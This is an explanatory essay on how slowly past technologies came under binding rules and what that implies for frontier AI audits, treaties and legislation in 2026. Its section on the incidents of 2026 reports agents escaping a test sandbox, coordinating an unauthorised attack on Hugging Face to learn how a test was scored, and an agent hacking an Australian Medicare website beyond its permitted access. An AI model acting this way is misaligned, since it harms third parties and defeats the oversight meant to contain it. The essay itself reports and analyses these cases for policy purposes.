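In 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring independent audits of large frontier developers, a requirement that Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as unique among state AI laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year.

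The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. These rules are stricter than the rating agencies' old arrangement, in which a failed sale could cost an agency most of its fee. But an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer, and the Act's audit provisions do not stop a developer from replacing an auditor it finds too severe.

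The developer must let the auditor see whatever it reasonably needs, but can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the Act, including with the safety framework it wrote for itself, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which at least lets outsiders notice a poor audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, at most 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for any company the audit rule covers. The Act does not set up licensing for auditors or inspection of their work.

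California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors but does not require any AI company to have an audit. From January 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must join a public register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from reviewing their own work, having ties that would impair their independence, or assigning staff who had a significant role at the company in the audited work during the previous year.

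The legislature weakened one of the independence rules before passing the bill. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. Evidence from rating agencies suggests that this matters. In 2016, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that rating analysts who later moved to companies they had rated gave those companies higher ratings shortly before leaving.

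The state registers auditors without endorsing them or testing their competence. Its agency "may" investigate reports of misconduct and can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's own independence standards, and their licensing board handles complaints about them. Relying on complaints is risky because the audited company, which sees most of the auditor's work, has little reason to report an auditor for being lenient. The law does protect an auditing firm's employees if they report leniency.

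Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by MLex (2026), expects California's legislation to lead to audit requirements and 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

| | Who pays | Who chooses | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rating agencies before 2008** | The issuer | The issuer | The SEC, which from 2006 had oversight powers but none over rating methods |
| **Clark and Hadfield's proposal** | The AI company | The AI company, from a licensed list | A government that tests results and can revoke licences |
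| **Illinois SB 315** | The developer | The developer | No body set up to do so |
| **California AB 1405** | Normally the audited company | Normally the audited company, from a register | A state agency or the accountancy board, mainly after complaints |

In all four, the company under review normally chooses and pays the auditor, so reliable audits depend mostly on whoever checks the auditor. Clark and Hadfield find the system for medical devices more promising. Officials from several countries attend some of the private auditors' inspections to check that the auditors do them properly. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to say how well this worked.

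Stronger evidence comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment introduced all three changes together, it does not show which mattered most.

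A state could copy the first two by charging developers a levy and assigning the auditors itself. Repeating the measurements would be harder. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney with the same instrument. Checking an AI audit properly would often mean testing the model again, and neither state's law gives officials the right to do that.

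## What the eight cases share and where they differ

In every case that ended with a binding rule, the rule came at least nine years after the first credible warning. In the table below, nuclear safeguards and the Biological Weapons Convention have separate rows because the treaties turned out differently. A treaty counts as binding from the year it took effect. Where several rules followed one another, the table uses the date of the first one that covered most of the activity.

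| Case | First credible warning | Triggering event | First binding rule | Effective enforcement | Years, warning to rule | Years, rule to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control of atomic energy** | 1944 | Hiroshima, 1945 | None | None | No rule | No rule |
| **Nuclear tests** | 1954 | Castle Bravo, 1954 | 1963, except underground | 1963 | 9 | 0 |
| **Spread of nuclear weapons** | 1944 | None | 1970 | 1997, in part | 26 | 27 |
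| **Biological weapons** | 1925 | None | 1975 | None | 50 | Not reached |
| **Leaded petrol (US)** | 1925 | None | 1973 | 1986 | 48 | 13 |
| **Ozone layer** | 1974 | Ozone hole, 1985 | 1989 | 1989 | 15 | 0 |
| **Securities (US)** | 1913 | Crash of 1929, then bank failures | 1933 | 1934 | 20 | 1 |
| **Bank capital** | 1982 | Latin American debt crisis, 1982 | 1992 | 1993 | 10 | 1 |
| **Derivatives (US)** | 1994 | Crash of 2008 | 2010 | 2013 | 16 | 3 |

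Most of the delay usually came before the rule was made. In five of the nine rows, enforcement followed within three years, because other governments could detect violations from a distance or a regulator already had the staff and legal powers to check compliance.

### Doubtful dates

Some of the warnings could be dated differently. The delay over bank capital is 18 years if counted from the Herstatt failure of 1974 instead of the debt crisis. The delay for derivatives is counted from 1994, when Congress's auditors warned about the failure of a large dealer, but it falls to 12 years if counted from the CFTC's request for comment in 1998. The date for biological weapons is the least certain. Governments signed a protocol against using them in war in 1925, so they evidently saw a danger by then. But that protocol was also a binding rule of a kind, and if it counts as the first, then the rule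 came promptly and only the enforcement never came.

Narrower rules often came earlier. Kansas had a securities law in 1911, several places briefly banned leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. An extract in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* says the IAEA also inspected some nuclear plants before 1970, where a supplier had made inspection a condition of sale.

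The start of effective enforcement is even harder to date. The date for petrol is 1986, when the limit that removed nearly all the lead took effect. The main international banks met the capital standard in 1993, but they were already finding ways around it. The date for derivatives covers clearing, while credit ratings, the other half of that case, never got a comparable rule. The date for nuclear safeguards is the year of the Additional Protocol, which only some states have accepted.

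Two of the cases never reached enforcement. No treaty put atomic energy under international control, and the ban on biological weapons has had no inspectors for 51 years. A complete ban on nuclear tests would be a third if it were counted separately, since the 1996 treaty is still not in force.

### Five common generalisations

Some rules followed disasters, but others did not. Congress disregarded warnings about both securities and derivatives, and in each case passed a law after a crash. In weapons control, the wartime use of poison gas and atomic bombs prompted efforts to control them, according to the Arms Control Association's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020). But many governments had already agreed in 1899 not to use shells that spread poison gas, which nobody had yet developed. No accident preceded the American petrol rule of 1973, and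 the American aerosol ban came when ozone loss was still only a prediction. No rule followed the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk or the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management.

Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, make a looser claim that fits the cases better. They argue that governance often emerges when people perceive an extreme risk, which can happen before any disaster. This fits ozone well but the Biological Weapons Convention, one of their own examples, less well, since the United States had already given up its biological weapons, partly because it considered them militarily unimportant.

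The superpowers' failure to agree on inspections for a complete test ban supports the claim that agreement needs verification. But the Biological Weapons Convention was agreed without a verification system, and it is not a rare exception. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) report in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight.

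But states sometimes break treaties they have signed, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. The security analyst Paul Scharre, in a book chapter excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, argues that states need to be able to see whether others comply, with or without formal inspections, as they can with warships and missile-defence sites, which are hard to hide. He also thinks that fear of retaliation deters violations more than the treaty itself does. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield, while Japan used it against China, which had none. A rule without inspectors is therefore most likely to hold when violations are visible or the victim can reply in kind, and the secret Soviet work on biological weapons met neither condition.

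Control seems easier with few producers because they are easier to find and monitor, but each one also has more power to refuse. A handful of chemical companies made most CFCs, and only three governments had to agree on the test ban of 1963. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes the number of countries needed among the conditions that make arms control feasible. In other cases, having few parties was not enough. Only one country could make atomic bombs in 1946 and only one other had to be persuaded, but the negotiations still failed. Ethyl sold nearly all the lead additive in America in the 1920s, and two rating agencies dominated their market before 2008. The rating agencies still had enough power to refuse in 2010 that the SEC backed down.

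Substitutes did much to protect the ozone layer, because CFC producers could sell the replacements. The test ban also worked partly because the superpowers had a substitute, which was to test underground. Leaded petrol had a substitute too, since alcohol was available in the 1920s, but General Motors could not patent alcohol, and lead stayed in petrol for another half-century. A substitute shortens the delay when the companies that would have to switch expect to profit from it. With petrol, that happened only after carmakers needed unleaded fuel for their catalytic converters.

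Industry opposition was the main source of delay in regulating leaded petrol, as Kehoe's rule shows. Many accounts explain delay in general this way, but industry opposition explains much less about atomic energy, where both sides were governments. In banking, some American firms wanted foreign rivals to hold more capital. Even with derivatives, where dealers lobbied, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC led the opposition to the CFTC's review.

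### Four causes of lag

Rules can come late because nobody knows about the harm, because people know but disagree about what to do, because they agree but nobody has the power to impose a rule, or because someone has that power and does not use it. Most cases involve more than one of these causes, so choosing a main cause for each takes some judgement.

Ignorance was the main cause of delay only for the ozone layer. Companies had sold CFCs for more than 40 years before the 1974 warning, although in small amounts at first. The table leaves out those years because it starts from the warning. From 1974 to 1987 the cause of delay was disagreement, first over whether the prediction was right and then over who should cut CFCs.

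Disagreement also explains most of the delay over atomic energy, nuclear tests and derivatives. Washington and Moscow disagreed about who should disarm first, and later about how much doubt about compliance to accept in a test ban. On derivatives, Alan Greenspan expected losses too, but thought that dealers would police one another, and Congress accepted his view. Disagreement was also the main obstacle to controlling the spread of nuclear weapons until the late 1960s, when the superpowers came to share an interest in preventing it. After that, part of the problem was that the IAEA went years without using its power to conduct special inspections.

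Bank regulators in the 1980s broadly agreed that banks held too little capital, but none of them could set a standard for foreign banks until American and British regulators used access to the New York and London markets as leverage. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed on a complete ban but gave nobody the power to check compliance.

Congress had the power to act on leaded petrol from 1925 and on securities from 1913, but did not use it for decades. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also left their powers unused, on a smaller scale, when capital rules were already in force.

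The causes call for different remedies. More research in the 1950s might have exposed the danger of CFCs earlier. But Silicon Valley Bank failed while its supervisors were still collecting evidence, and more evidence about leaded petrol would not have ended the dispute, because the seller set the standard of proof. Disagreement and failure to act are hard to separate in practice, because people who profit from an activity can prolong disagreement, which gives those with power a reason not to use it.

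### Rules made before the harm

All eight activities were doing harm, or putting outsiders at serious risk, before a general rule limited them, because that was a condition for inclusion. A fairer sample would also contain rules that came before the harm, such as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Asilomar conference of 1975 and the ban on blinding lasers of 1995.

The Antarctic Treaty kept military bases and nuclear weapons off the continent and let its members inspect one another's stations. According to *Antarctic arms control as past precedent*, the United States led the negotiations and at first saw the treaty as an isolated arrangement, but some officials soon hoped to use the idea elsewhere. Later agreements took broad inspiration from it, but differences between regions limited how much they could copy.

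The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit. There was already some evidence of the danger, because an American nuclear test in space had damaged several satellites in 1962. No country has yet put a nuclear weapon in orbit, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), although Russia is allegedly building one for use in space.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. Leading researchers had already called for a pause on the experiments that worried them most. The conference recommended precautions based on risk, and in 1976 the American government made similar guidelines a condition of its research grants. The government loosened them within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than scientists had feared, so a sample limited to proven dangers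 would leave this case out.

The ban on blinding lasers came closest to being too late. Sweden and Switzerland proposed it in 1986, when many governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Campaigners compared the lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two models for sale, and governments adopted the ban that October. Human Rights Watch says the weapons were then on the verge of full-scale production. By July 2024 the ban had 110 parties, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

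Complying with these rules required little sacrifice. Antarctica had limited military value, and most armed forces thought the same of lasers that blinded people. The biologists gave up some experiments for a matter of months. An older example shows that support for a ban can fade when the banned weapon becomes more useful. In 1899 governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, expecting more accurate airships soon. By 1907 aircraft looked useful, and France, Germany and Italy opposed renewing the ban. An Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in 1911.

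*Controlling Tomorrow* (2019) offers another reason early limits are rare. States keep new technology secret to stop others from copying it, but secrecy also prevents each state from judging how close its rivals are. By the time the leader learns that others are catching up, the technology is usually already emerging. The American atomic monopoly fits this account, since General Groves's secrecy helped persuade Truman that a Soviet bomb was many years away.

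*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026), published in July in the Arms Control Association's journal, proposes acting earlier. It argues that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. For example, a laboratory's decision about releasing a model can affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. The article introduces an initiative for governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before early choices limit later ones. The four earlier rules support this proposal only in part. They show that governments and scientists can act on a predicted danger, but none required anyone to give up something very valuable for long.

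### The case for waiting

Some scholars think a delay can be useful. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people make technologies safer mainly by trial and error. If a regulator allows no trial until someone has proved it harmless, nobody learns from small failures, and society loses the safety improvements that a new technology might bring. Cihon and colleagues similarly warn that locking in a badly designed global AI body could be worse than having many separate ones, because it could block better efforts, and that its public failure could discredit later proposals.

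These arguments differ from simply opposing limits. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), for instance, object in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would cheat and gain an advantage, which would remain a problem however long the United States waited.

Whether waiting pays depends on which is harder to undo, the rule or the activity. Suppose an activity brings society 10 a year, with a 40% chance that it also does damage of 31 a year, and a one-year study would settle the question. Over ten years, the expected results are:

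| Policy | First year | Next nine years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban it permanently** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Wait, then ban it if harmful** | −2.4 | 54 | 51.6 |
| **Ban it, then lift the ban if harmless** | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| **Wait, then find it too late to ban** | −2.4 | −21.6 | −24 |

If the ban would be permanent, waiting a year is much better than banning first. If legislators can lift the ban, banning first is slightly better, provided that researchers can study the activity while it is banned. Wildavsky would reply that researchers often can't. But if the activity becomes too entrenched to stop, waiting gives the worst result.

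The example also assumes that someone uses the year to do the study. With leaded petrol, Congress never funded the research that the 1926 committee asked for, and regulators learned very little over most of the next four decades.

The Montreal Protocol was an early rule that did help to entrench a mistake. It encouraged the use of HFCs, which are greenhouse gases, and its members did not agree to phase them down until 29 years later. Waiting for a perfect substitute would still probably have been worse for both the climate and the ozone layer. Over a century, a kilogram of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, causes about seven to eight times as much warming as a kilogram of HFC-134a, which often replaced it.

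Waiting can also make an agreement harder to reach. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues cite these figures to show that negotiations slow as participation and stakes grow. The later talks also covered many subjects besides tariffs, so the number of countries does not explain the whole difference. If more countries and companies acquire a stake in an activity every year, a treaty that would take months to negotiate now could take years later.

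### How treaties end

Stating in advance when a rule should end can reduce the risk of a bad early rule. Treaties rarely do this. Finke examined eight treaty regimes, covering nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets criteria for ending the whole agreement, such as evidence that the danger has passed.

Arms control treaties have provisions for the passage of time or for a member that wants to leave. The START treaty of 1991, which limited American and Soviet nuclear forces, was to last 15 years unless the parties extended it. Several weapons treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the treaty on missile defences in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many other members do not recognise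 its withdrawal. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, notice from one party could end the agreement for everyone, and Japan gave that notice in 1934.

Finke recommends an initial period of five years for an agreement to limit the computing power used to train AI. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a large AI data centre. This notice period is fairly short, since about 72% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required a longer one.

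Finke recognises that companies expecting a limit to lapse could spend the final months preparing to expand. The 1899 balloon ban suggests a further risk, because it expired just as governments were beginning to see how useful aerial bombing could be.

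## Which lessons hold for advanced AI

A lesson from an earlier case applies to AI only if AI shares the features that produced the lesson. Six features made rules easier or harder to obtain in the eight cases.

| Feature | Closest earlier case | Frontier AI in 2026 | Effect on rule-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Derivatives, which grew ninefold in ten years | The length of task that models can complete doubles about every four months | Hinders |
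| **Visibility of inputs** | Nuclear material, which inspectors can account for | Inspectors could count chips but not easily see what runs on them | Helps with training, less with use |
| **Ease of copying** | Germs, which multiply | Anyone who has a model's file can copy it | Hinders |
| **Who develops it** | Petrol companies and CFC producers | A few private companies | Helps within a country |
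| **Agreement about the harm** | Fallout in the 1950s | Wide concern, but no agreement on how likely a catastrophe is | Hinders |
| **Breadth of benefit** | Bank lending | Uses in almost every industry | Hinders bans more than conditions |

### Speed

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it found that the task length at which models succeed half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, put it at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026)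 gives roughly four months.

If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it doubles six times during a two-year legislative process and ends up 64 times as long. If models could do an hour's work when legislators drafted the bill, they could do eight working days' work when it passed. This growth depends heavily on the doubling time. A doubling time of 89 days gives a factor of about 290, and one of 196 days gives about 13.

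METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit, so the measurements no longer show clearly whether the trend is continuing. No one can project the trend very far either, because nine years, the shortest delay between a warning and a rule in the earlier cases, would contain 27 doublings and turn a one-hour task into one of 134 million hours. A model that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous.

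The calculation is still useful for comparing procedures. Task length grows by about 41% during a 60-day safety review, far less than a factor of 64. The speed of AI progress is therefore a stronger argument against writing every detail into a statute than against testing models before release.

Attackers have become faster too. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. His round figures are weaker evidence than a measured trend, but they show a change in the same direction.

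### Chips, copies and companies

Governments can trace legal sales of chips in some detail. Licensing records released in November 2026 show that the American government had approved 150,000 chips for the Chinese company Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, as Lau and colleagues report. It is harder to see what a model does once it is running, even for its developer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI searched the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website almost two months earlier. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on its own, for example by using websites and writing code.) Counting every chip in OpenAI's data centres would not have revealed the break-in.

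The sharpest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI models can be easily copied. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that nuclear-armed states guard their weapons with soldiers and technical locks, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models quickly and widely. Some developers also publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. A bill introduced in the US House in October 2026 would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices, according to MeriTalk, but it could not withdraw the copies that other people already have.

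Gibbons also compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. An AI company's head answers to investors. A legislature can at least bind a company, which it cannot do to a foreign power. But governments do not always push companies towards caution. Anthropic lost a contract with the US Department of Defense after refusing to drop its concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Courts have called that action unlawful.

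### Harm and benefit

Ethyl insisted for decades that nobody had proved its product harmful, while several leaders of AI companies have warned about their own products. In 2025, according to AP, Dario Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. An AP-NORC poll in September 2026 found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

People who share this concern can still disagree about what to do. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Measurements of baby teeth and ozone eventually gave governments shared facts about fallout and CFCs, but no measurement yet does this for the chance of an AI catastrophe.

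The benefits of AI are also unusually broad. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, which Minval published in Russian translation, contrasts the fairly limited uses of nuclear technology with AI's spread through almost every part of the economy. A ban on AI would therefore be costly and have many opponents. Such wide use is less of an obstacle to rules on how companies develop AI. Almost every industry depends on bank loans, for example, yet regulators limit how banks lend.

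### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks in a "sandbox", a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, divided the work among teams and found a flaw that let them reach the internet, according to Gibbons in War on the Rocks. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

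METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Gibbons writes that the agents were seeking information they needed for a task its designers had considered impossible. METR adds that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

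The Australian break-in happened a month earlier but took longer to come to light. On 19 June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. One agency's systems did not give the agent the non-public data it sought, so it hacked into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved unpublished statistics and internal files, but OpenAI's review found no sign that it had seen patients' records. The dates in Information Age's timeline divide the delay into three parts.

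| What had not yet happened | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI had not recorded the break-in** | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| **OpenAI had not told the Australian government** | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| **The prime minister's office had not heard** | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox for tips from the public, and officials at the agency responsible for Medicare didn't check it for almost 36 hours. A law requiring prompt reports could have removed most of the 29 days, but would not by itself have shortened the other 63. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitored models in real time during tests. He said this had let OpenAI report another intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*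 (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that the company admitted at the same hearing that its first responses "fell short".

### What governments did

Australia acted fastest. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the break-in. It plans to require companies to report such incidents promptly and to create a regulator that can test models and impose penalties. Companies that report on time would get some protection from penalties. Officials are also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI model. None of these measures applied to the Medicare case, in which the agent broke no existing law, according to HeadTopics. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies still decide whether to disclose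 such incidents and that the government expects to introduce its bill in 2027. Infobae adds that the announcement did not define when a model counts as out of control.

The European Union already had a binding law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the Act's duties on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

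In the United States, the federal rules were still voluntary in early December. MeriTalk reports that Trump's executive order of 2 June, which asked developers for early access to advanced models, explicitly rules out compulsory licences or permits.

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November, would make review compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model, and information about its training and safety tests, before first releasing it and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead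 if the government missed its deadline.

This bill would not have covered the Hugging Face or Medicare incidents, because OpenAI was using those agents internally. But the FRONTIER Act, introduced in June, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that one of the act's sponsors is adding audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build their successors. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

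The midterm elections of 3 November improved the prospects for such bills. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. That figure includes both voters who fear dangerous models and voters who complain about electricity bills and local building. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

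Trump can still veto a bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even getting past a Senate filibuster normally takes 60 votes, four more than they have.

The United States and China agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents would advance it the next week in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,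 2026).

Nothing Bessent described would limit what either country builds. The channel resembles the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow more than the test ban. Governments also can't use it to share what they don't know, and OpenAI took 29 days to tell a friendly government about an incident the company had already recorded.

### Were the incidents a triggering event?

The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that AI has not yet had a decisive moment comparable to the use of atomic bombs in 1945. According to the essay, the AI incidents are unlikely to sustain political pressure for long because they caused no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives. The Long-Term Capital Management crisis of 1998 was similar. Private money limited the losses, and Congress later exempted derivatives from regulation.

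Governments have responded differently this time. Australia promised a law within five months of the Medicare break-in, and members of both American parties are drafting bills. The break-in probably counts as a triggering event in Australia. Whether it becomes one in the United States will depend on whether enough Republicans, or Trump, support a bill in 2027.

The EU adopted its rule without such an event. In 2023 leading AI scientists signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). If that counts as the first credible warning, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models followed two years later, in August 2025, sooner than any rule in the eight cases. But the mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that machines might pursue purposes their makers did not really want, which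 would make the lag 65 years. The later date is more reasonable, because in 1960 no machine could do much harm in this way.

### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

People use nuclear history to argue both for restraint and for speed. Those who want an inspection agency cite the IAEA. In 2024 a commission reporting to the US Congress instead recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and the American energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the Manhattan Project comparison is useful for showing how much power a few individuals hold, but that it doesn't fit when it comes to democratic control or keeping the technology secure. She wants binding rules for every company and more time for the government to respond, with public releases delayed if necessary.

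The *Foreign Affairs* essay objects more broadly that the comparison makes nuclear governance look more successful than it was. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure, backed by security guarantees and threats to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb enough to build it. The essay also describes how close the Cuban missile crisis came to nuclear war, including how a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. In a sentence Gibbons quotes, the essay says that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful general capability.

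Vermeer is more favourable to the nuclear record. He counts the absence of nuclear war since 1945 and the fact that only ten states ever built the weapons among its "unequivocal successes". The absence of war is weak evidence about governance, because even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would have had a 44% chance of getting through 81 years without one. The small number of nuclear states is better evidence, because dozens of governments made separate decisions. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* explains that most of them weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against the bomb, and says that the non-proliferation system may still offer useful guidance for AI. That guidance would be hard to apply where giving something up is expensive. Sweden saved money by not building a bomb, but a country that gave up advanced AI would lose much of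 the technology's economic benefit.

Others defend the comparison as a way of thinking about danger. Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons rather than electrification, because it involves similar systemic risks, brinkmanship and inadequate institutions. Kluth thinks Cold War game theory helps explain the AI race, but he thinks the prisoner's dilemma may be too optimistic a model. He prefers Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

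In the earlier example of states A and B, each got −21 if both continued, and a state that stopped alone got −30, so continuing was always better. Now suppose that two racing states would cause a catastrophe worth −100 to each. If B continues, A does better to stop and accept −30. Each state then tries to convince the other that it will never stop, which makes the game of Chicken dangerous. If instead even one racing state would cause the catastrophe, neither gains by continuing alone, and each will stop if it trusts the other to do the same.

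The game the United States and China are playing therefore depends partly on what their leaders believe about the harm. Leaders who think the winner of the race gains everything will see a prisoner's dilemma, but if they think any winner would lose control of the AI, they will see a problem of trust. Better evidence about AI's dangers could make an agreement easier to reach even if the technology stayed the same. Kluth adds that Cold War game theory assumes the players are people, and thinks it no longer works once AI models become players too.

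AI Frontiers objects that nuclear comparisons distract from practical rules for particular sectors. That is a fair criticism of proposals to copy the IAEA for all AI. Vermeer is more selective, matching each of his four precedents to a different kind of AI. The nuclear precedent may fit a dangerous model that only its developer holds, but once the developer publishes the model, the genetic engineering precedent could apply instead.

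### Lessons that hold

The leaded petrol case suggests deciding before a dispute begins who has to prove what. This lesson holds for AI because the developer has most of the evidence, as Ethyl did. Between June and September 2026, only OpenAI had the records that revealed the Medicare break-in. A regulator that had to prove harm from public evidence would have had none to use, so it needs a right to see the developer's records and a rule requiring the developer to report.

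Silicon Valley Bank failed about 16 months after supervisors issued formal findings about its ability to meet withdrawals. Regulators therefore need a deadline for acting on a warning, as well as the power to act. This lesson doesn't depend on the technology, but it matters more for AI because the length of task that AI can complete would double four times in 16 months. The American AI Security Act sets a deadline but lets the developer proceed if the government is late, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default. Blocking release until the agency finished would protect the public better, but could let a slow agency hold up a harmless model indefinitely.

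Members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty. An AI law also needs limits that regulators can change. At the current pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow eightfold between annual reviews, compared with 64-fold if reviews took place every two years. Regulators would also have to watch for developers who meet a limit without reducing the danger, as banks did with risk weights.

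### Lessons that hold under a condition

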